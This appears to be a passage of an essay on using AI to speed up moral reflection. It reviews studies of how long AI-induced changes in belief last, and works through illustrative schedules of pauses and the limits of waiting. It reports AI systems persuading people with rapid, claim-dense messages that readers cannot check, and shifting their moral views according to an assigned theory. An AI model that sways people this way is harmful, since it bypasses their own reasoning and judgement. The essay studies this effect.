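People can also end up with better beliefs but worse judgement. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real and discussed them with AI. They did 21% better with the AI's help, but in the fourth week they did 15.3% worse on new items without help than they had at the start.

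Hills and Sliwa both think that someone with moral understanding can judge new cases. These researchers tested roughly that ability, though none of their tasks was a moral one. A family that accepts AI's verdict on the care home without working through it may be no better prepared when a doctor asks about a feeding tube. Doing worse without AI may not matter if AI is always there, but people who can't reason well without it are poorly equipped to notice when it is wrong.

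### Whether people stay convinced

Compressed reflection would be pointless if people's changes of mind lasted only as long as the conversation. Several researchers have therefore asked participants for their views again after a delay.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults talked, usually for less than ten minutes, with an AI system that argued for a political position. A month later, they retained between 36% and 42% of the initial change in their views. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI initially moved people's political attitudes by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, more than champion debaters did. Five to ten months later, the effect was 1.9 points.

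Changes in moral views may last better, at least over a shorter delay. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to judge 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, each person discussed the dilemmas with one of two AI systems, assigned at random. One argued from moral rules, such as never deliberately killing an innocent person, and the other from overall consequences. Each group moved towards the theory its AI system had argued for, and most of the resulting gap between the groups remained two weeks later.

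*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that a reflective conversation with AI also made people more willing to admit they could be wrong. The effect was moderate (g = 0.41) and just as large after 14 days. The table compares how much of each effect remained. The figures for moral leanings come from the gap between Lyu and colleagues' two groups, in standard deviations.

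| Source | What changed | Delay | Share of the first effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | About 100% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Leaning towards consequences | 2 weeks | About 74% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Leaning towards moral rules | 2 weeks | About 59% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Political attitudes | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
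| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political attitudes | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The effects seem to fade with time, but the studies differ in too many ways to show how fast. The effects of other kinds of teaching fade too. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared an AI tutor with a textbook for correcting false beliefs. The tutor was more effective at first, but its advantage had shrunk two months later.

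The lasting change may mean that people had internalised the arguments, as Lyu and colleagues suggest, but participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some could have remembered their earlier answers. More importantly, people were randomly assigned the theory they heard, so those who came to favour rules would probably have favoured consequences if they had talked to the other system. They could feel just as sure of their view two weeks later without having any better reason for it.

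Speed may make AI more persuasive. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI answered in less than a second with almost 300 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it persuaded people no better than debaters they had coached. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. People were largely unable to tell whether the claims were accurate. The researchers suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. They changed speed and length together, so we can't tell which made the difference.

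### What the waits would cost

These results give people a reason to keep some pauses in a process that AI speeds up. To estimate how much time the pauses would take, suppose that a moral question needs 200 rounds of work, each of which has to build on the last. Without AI, each round consists of 30 days of research, 2 days of discussion among the people who will decide, and 5 days of waiting, in which they sleep, go about their lives and absorb the arguments. These numbers are invented to illustrate which parts of the process matter most. In the other rows of the table, AI does the research in an hour, or about 0.04 days.

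| Schedule | Days per round | Days for 200 rounds | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human research, 5-day waits | 37 | 7,400 | 20.3 |
| AI research, 5-day waits | 7.04 | 1,408 | 3.9 |
| AI research, 1-day waits | 3.04 | 608 | 1.7 |
| AI research, no waits | 2.04 | 408 | 1.1 |

AI does the research more than 700 times as fast, but the whole process is only about five times as fast, because people still need to wait seven days in every round. These waits took up 14% of the original schedule and take up 71% of the new one, so anyone in a hurry would be tempted to cut them first. A compromise would be to wait one day per round, which gives people a night's sleep each time and adds 200 days compared with not waiting at all.

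The five-day waits add much less time if the group has more than one question to settle, because it can discuss one while the others wait. Suppose it has three. It can discuss the first for two days, the second for the next two and the third for two more, and by then the first is almost ready for its next round. Each question still takes 1,408 days, and the last finishes about four days after the first. Discussing the three questions one after another with no waits would take 1,224 days, so the waits add fewer than 200 days, compared with 1,000 when there is only one question. With four questions, the group would have something to discuss every day, and the waits would add almost no time.

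This is much like Wallas's advice about working on several problems at once. It might not work as well if the questions interfere with each other, or if the group needs real rest, since six days of arguing about other moral questions is a different kind of break from six days of ordinary life.

The schedule also assumes that five days is a useful wait, and there is no evidence for that or any other figure. One day would be enough if people need to sleep on an argument only once, but five days would usually be far too short if they need to see how a decision turns out.

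### When waiting is not enough

People can't schedule experience as they schedule discussion. Five days may pass in which the parent is well, the family is busy and no one learns anything, and the week that would have changed their minds may come a month after they have decided. Some questions in a long reflection call for experience that nobody has yet. For example, no one has lived in a society that has settled other stars, and people can't learn what that is like by sleeping on the question for more nights.

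People might also endorse conclusions they don't understand. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he expects people to hand more and more decisions to AI advisers. He thinks many don't have strong views and will be "happy to be guided". If so, a group could agree with AI at the end of each of the 200 rounds and finish with values that none of its members could defend.

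Defenders of compressed reflection can reply that people should keep the pauses and ask the question again after a delay before they do anything irreversible. In the meantime, they could act on the answer in ways they can undo. For example, the family could arrange a two-week stay at the care home before selling the parent's house. This would give them some of the experience they lack, and they would get it by deciding quickly rather than by waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly suggest that countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for a time, so that people can first use AI to think about how to govern settlement.

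How much we would learn by asking people again depends on what we ask. Participants in Lyu and colleagues' experiment would have passed a simple test of whether they still agreed two weeks later, whichever theory they had heard. It would be more revealing to ask people to explain their view without AI's help and apply it to a new case. They could also hear the opposing argument from a system instructed to make it. If people changed their minds after a few months, that wouldn't show which answer was right, since they might only have forgotten good arguments, but it would be a reason to delay a major decision such as selling a house.

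Current AI tools do little to encourage reflection over time. *Reflective Computing* (2026) reviews twelve AI systems, most of them for making decisions or writing, and finds only one that supports it. The systems that slow people down usually do so by forcing them to pause. This can stop someone acting on impulse, but it can't make them think, and people under pressure will look for ways around it.

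Pauses are also harder to keep when others don't pause. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that competition may reward whoever is least careful, so a country that stopped to reflect could lose ground to one that didn't. A family deciding about a care home usually has no rival, though a waiting list may put pressure on it to decide. For decisions about space, the delay would work only if the countries able to launch probes agreed to it in advance. Countries and families could also make the delay last until people have learned what they need to know, instead of a fixed number of days. The family, for example, could agree not to sell the house until the parent had stayed at the care home and they had seen at least one bad night there.
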